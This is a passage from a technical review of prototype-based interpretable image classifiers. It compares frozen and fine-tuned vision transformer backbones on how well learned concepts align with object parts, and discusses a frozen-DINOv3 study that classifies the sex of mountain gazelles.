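DeiT, which was pretrained with labels, lost much less, but its codes were already much worse than those of the same-sized DINOv2 model before any fine-tuning (23.3 against 34.0 for part overlap). Its accuracy at that point was higher, but DeiT had the advantage of training on ImageNet labels, and PartImageNet's photographs come from ImageNet. The comparison supports the view that self-supervision gives patch tokens that are better organised by part, though it covers only one prototype method and two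 small transformers. The two models also differ in patch size and amount of pretraining data, so the labels may not account for the whole gap.

Class labels can weaken the prototypes even when the backbone stays frozen. Adding ProtoQuant's classifier stage on the frozen ViT-B raised probe accuracy from 85.2% to 87.8% but lowered part overlap from 33.7 to 26.5. PIP-Net's classifier stage raised accuracy from 76.9% to 87.5% but lowered part overlap from 29.0 to 24.9. Labels don't always do harm, since the same stage raised PIP-Net's purity on CUB from 37.3 to 47.0.

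Pardyl and colleagues also trained PIP-Net on its original convolutional backbones, using its published schedule. After the label-free stage, foreground purity on PartImageNet was 15.8 with ConvNeXt and 27.0 with ResNet, compared with 68.5 with frozen DINOv2. The ConvNeXt score is close to the 14.9 for a reference method whose concepts have no shared meaning between images.

With ConvNeXt, a linear probe reached only 17.5% accuracy at that stage, and adding the classifier stage brought foreground purity only to 17.7, so PIP-Net may have trained poorly in this set-up. These runs changed the backbone's architecture and pretraining as well as its tuning, so they are much weaker evidence about freezing than the ProtoQuant experiment.

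The published PIP-Net has the purest prototypes reported on CUB even though its backbone was tuned, so tuning does not always ruin prototypes. This is possibly because PIP-Net keeps its agreement loss active while it trains with labels. ProtoQuant's recipe fine-tunes for classification alone, before the codebook exists, so nothing preserves the parts. Zhu and colleagues' ablation fits this explanation, because tuning with class labels reduced consistency and their contrastive loss more than restored it.

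### Which frozen backbone gives the best parts

A frozen backbone's features can't improve, so the choice of backbone matters more. Pardyl and colleagues trained DisParQ on PartImageNet with six frozen backbones. All except DINOv2 and DINOv3 had been trained on images paired with text. The table gives the results in per cent, again calculated mostly from published differences. SigLIP2 has two versions, and the table shows the more accurate one.

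| Backbone | Pretraining data | Probe accuracy | Foreground purity | Part overlap | Cross-image overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | images | 89.2 | 81.5 | 35.9 | 16.3 |
| DINOv3 | images | 87.0 | 76.1 | 33.1 | 12.6 |
| TIPSv2 | images and text | 85.6 | 71.1 | 29.8 | 10.5 |
| SigLIP2 | images and text | 86.8 | 69.4 | 29.8 | 10.7 |
| CLIP | images and text | 82.9 | 68.7 | 31.0 | 12.0 |
| CLIP-DINOiser | images and text | 79.8 | 60.9 | 24.7 | 13.3 |

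DINOv2 had the best result on seven of the eight concept measures. Most of the other backbones did better on the eighth, impurity, which measures how evenly a concept's area is spread over different parts and background. DINOv3 came second on foreground purity and part overlap, but its cross-image overlap was lower than that of CLIP-DINOiser, a version of CLIP adapted to give cleaner patch features.

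DINOv3 did worse than DINOv2, which is surprising because Siméoni and colleagues designed DINOv3's training to protect patch features. The comparison may favour DINOv2 for reasons unrelated to the features. Pardyl and colleagues ran their other ablations on DINOv2, so the settings probably suit it best. DINOv3 also uses patches of 16 pixels instead of 14, which gives a coarser grid and affects measures that depend on boundaries. Each result comes from a single run. DINOv2's lead over the backbones trained with text is larger, at 10 points or more of foreground purity, and patch size can't explain its lead over TIPSv2, which uses the same size.

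SigLIP2 was almost four points more accurate than CLIP, but CLIP's concepts overlapped parts slightly better, so the ranking by accuracy again differs from the ranking by part overlap.

### A small dataset: telling male gazelles from female ones

Freezing the backbone is also useful when there are few training images, because a large network can easily memorise them. *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (Boneh Shitrit, Kedem and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen DINOv3 ViT-L to classify the sex of mountain gazelles, an endangered species, in photographs from automatic cameras. Males have long, ringed horns and heavier necks, but the horns are often blurred or hidden.

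The dataset has 1,833 cropped photographs, 1,244 of females and 589 of males. Boneh Shitrit and colleagues divided it by camera, so that the network couldn't score well by recognising a familiar location. They trained on 1,109 photographs and tested on 240.

Each of the 96 prototypes is a set of 4 to 12 vectors, which start as real patch tokens. To find them, the method keeps the 30% of patches in each training photograph that receive the most attention from the class token, groups them by similarity, and then picks representative groups from the whole training set. Unlike ProtoViT's sub-prototypes, the vectors of a prototype don't have to match neighbouring patches, which suits features such as a pair of horns that may be some distance apart.

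The vectors of a prototype compete for patches, so matching two of them to the same horn has little benefit. Each vector also loses weight gradually as its best similarity falls past a learned threshold. With the initial threshold of 0.2, a vector keeps 95% of its weight at a best similarity of 0.5 and 27% at 0.1. The prototype's score is the average over all its vectors, including those that lost weight, so reducing the weight of vectors for missing parts can't raise the score.

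Boneh Shitrit and colleagues report macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each sex and averages the two results.

| Method | Backbone | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net adapted to several patch sizes (earlier work) | other | 0.754 |
| Plain ConvNeXt (earlier work) | ConvNeXt | 0.758 |
| One vector per prototype | frozen DINOv3 | 0.838 |
| Sets of vectors | frozen DINOv3 | 0.878 |
| Linear probe | frozen DINOv3 | 0.891 |

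The set prototypes came within 1.3 points of the linear probe, a difference of about three test photographs. They beat the single-vector version by about nine photographs, which suggests that using sets of vectors helps, though the test set is small.

The 12-point improvement over earlier work can't come from the prototypes, because a linear probe on the same features scored even higher. It comes from DINOv3's features, from freezing them, or from both. Boneh Shitrit and colleagues call the frozen backbone a critical safeguard against overfitting, but they didn't compare it with a fine-tuned DINOv3, so this benefit is plausible but unproven. Freezing clearly reduced the training needed. The prototypes have at most 1.2 million trainable parameters, compared with about 300 million in a backbone of this size, and training took ten epochs.

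The most influential prototypes marked horns, necks and bodies in the published pictures, but there are no part annotations to measure this. Three other prototypes marked the habitat, which can predict sex because males and females don't appear equally often at every camera. Boneh Shitrit and colleagues deleted these three and retrained the classifier for three epochs. Macro-F1 fell only to 0.874, and they concluded that the network relies on anatomy rather than the surroundings.

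The test does not fully support that conclusion. Deleting a prototype removes the habitat patches from the explanation, but DINOv3's attention may already have copied information about the habitat into the tokens on the gazelle. Freezing the backbone preserves any such mixing learned in pretraining, and neither the pictures nor the pruning would reveal it. A better test would be to replace the background behind the same gazelles and check whether the horn and neck prototypes keep their scores.
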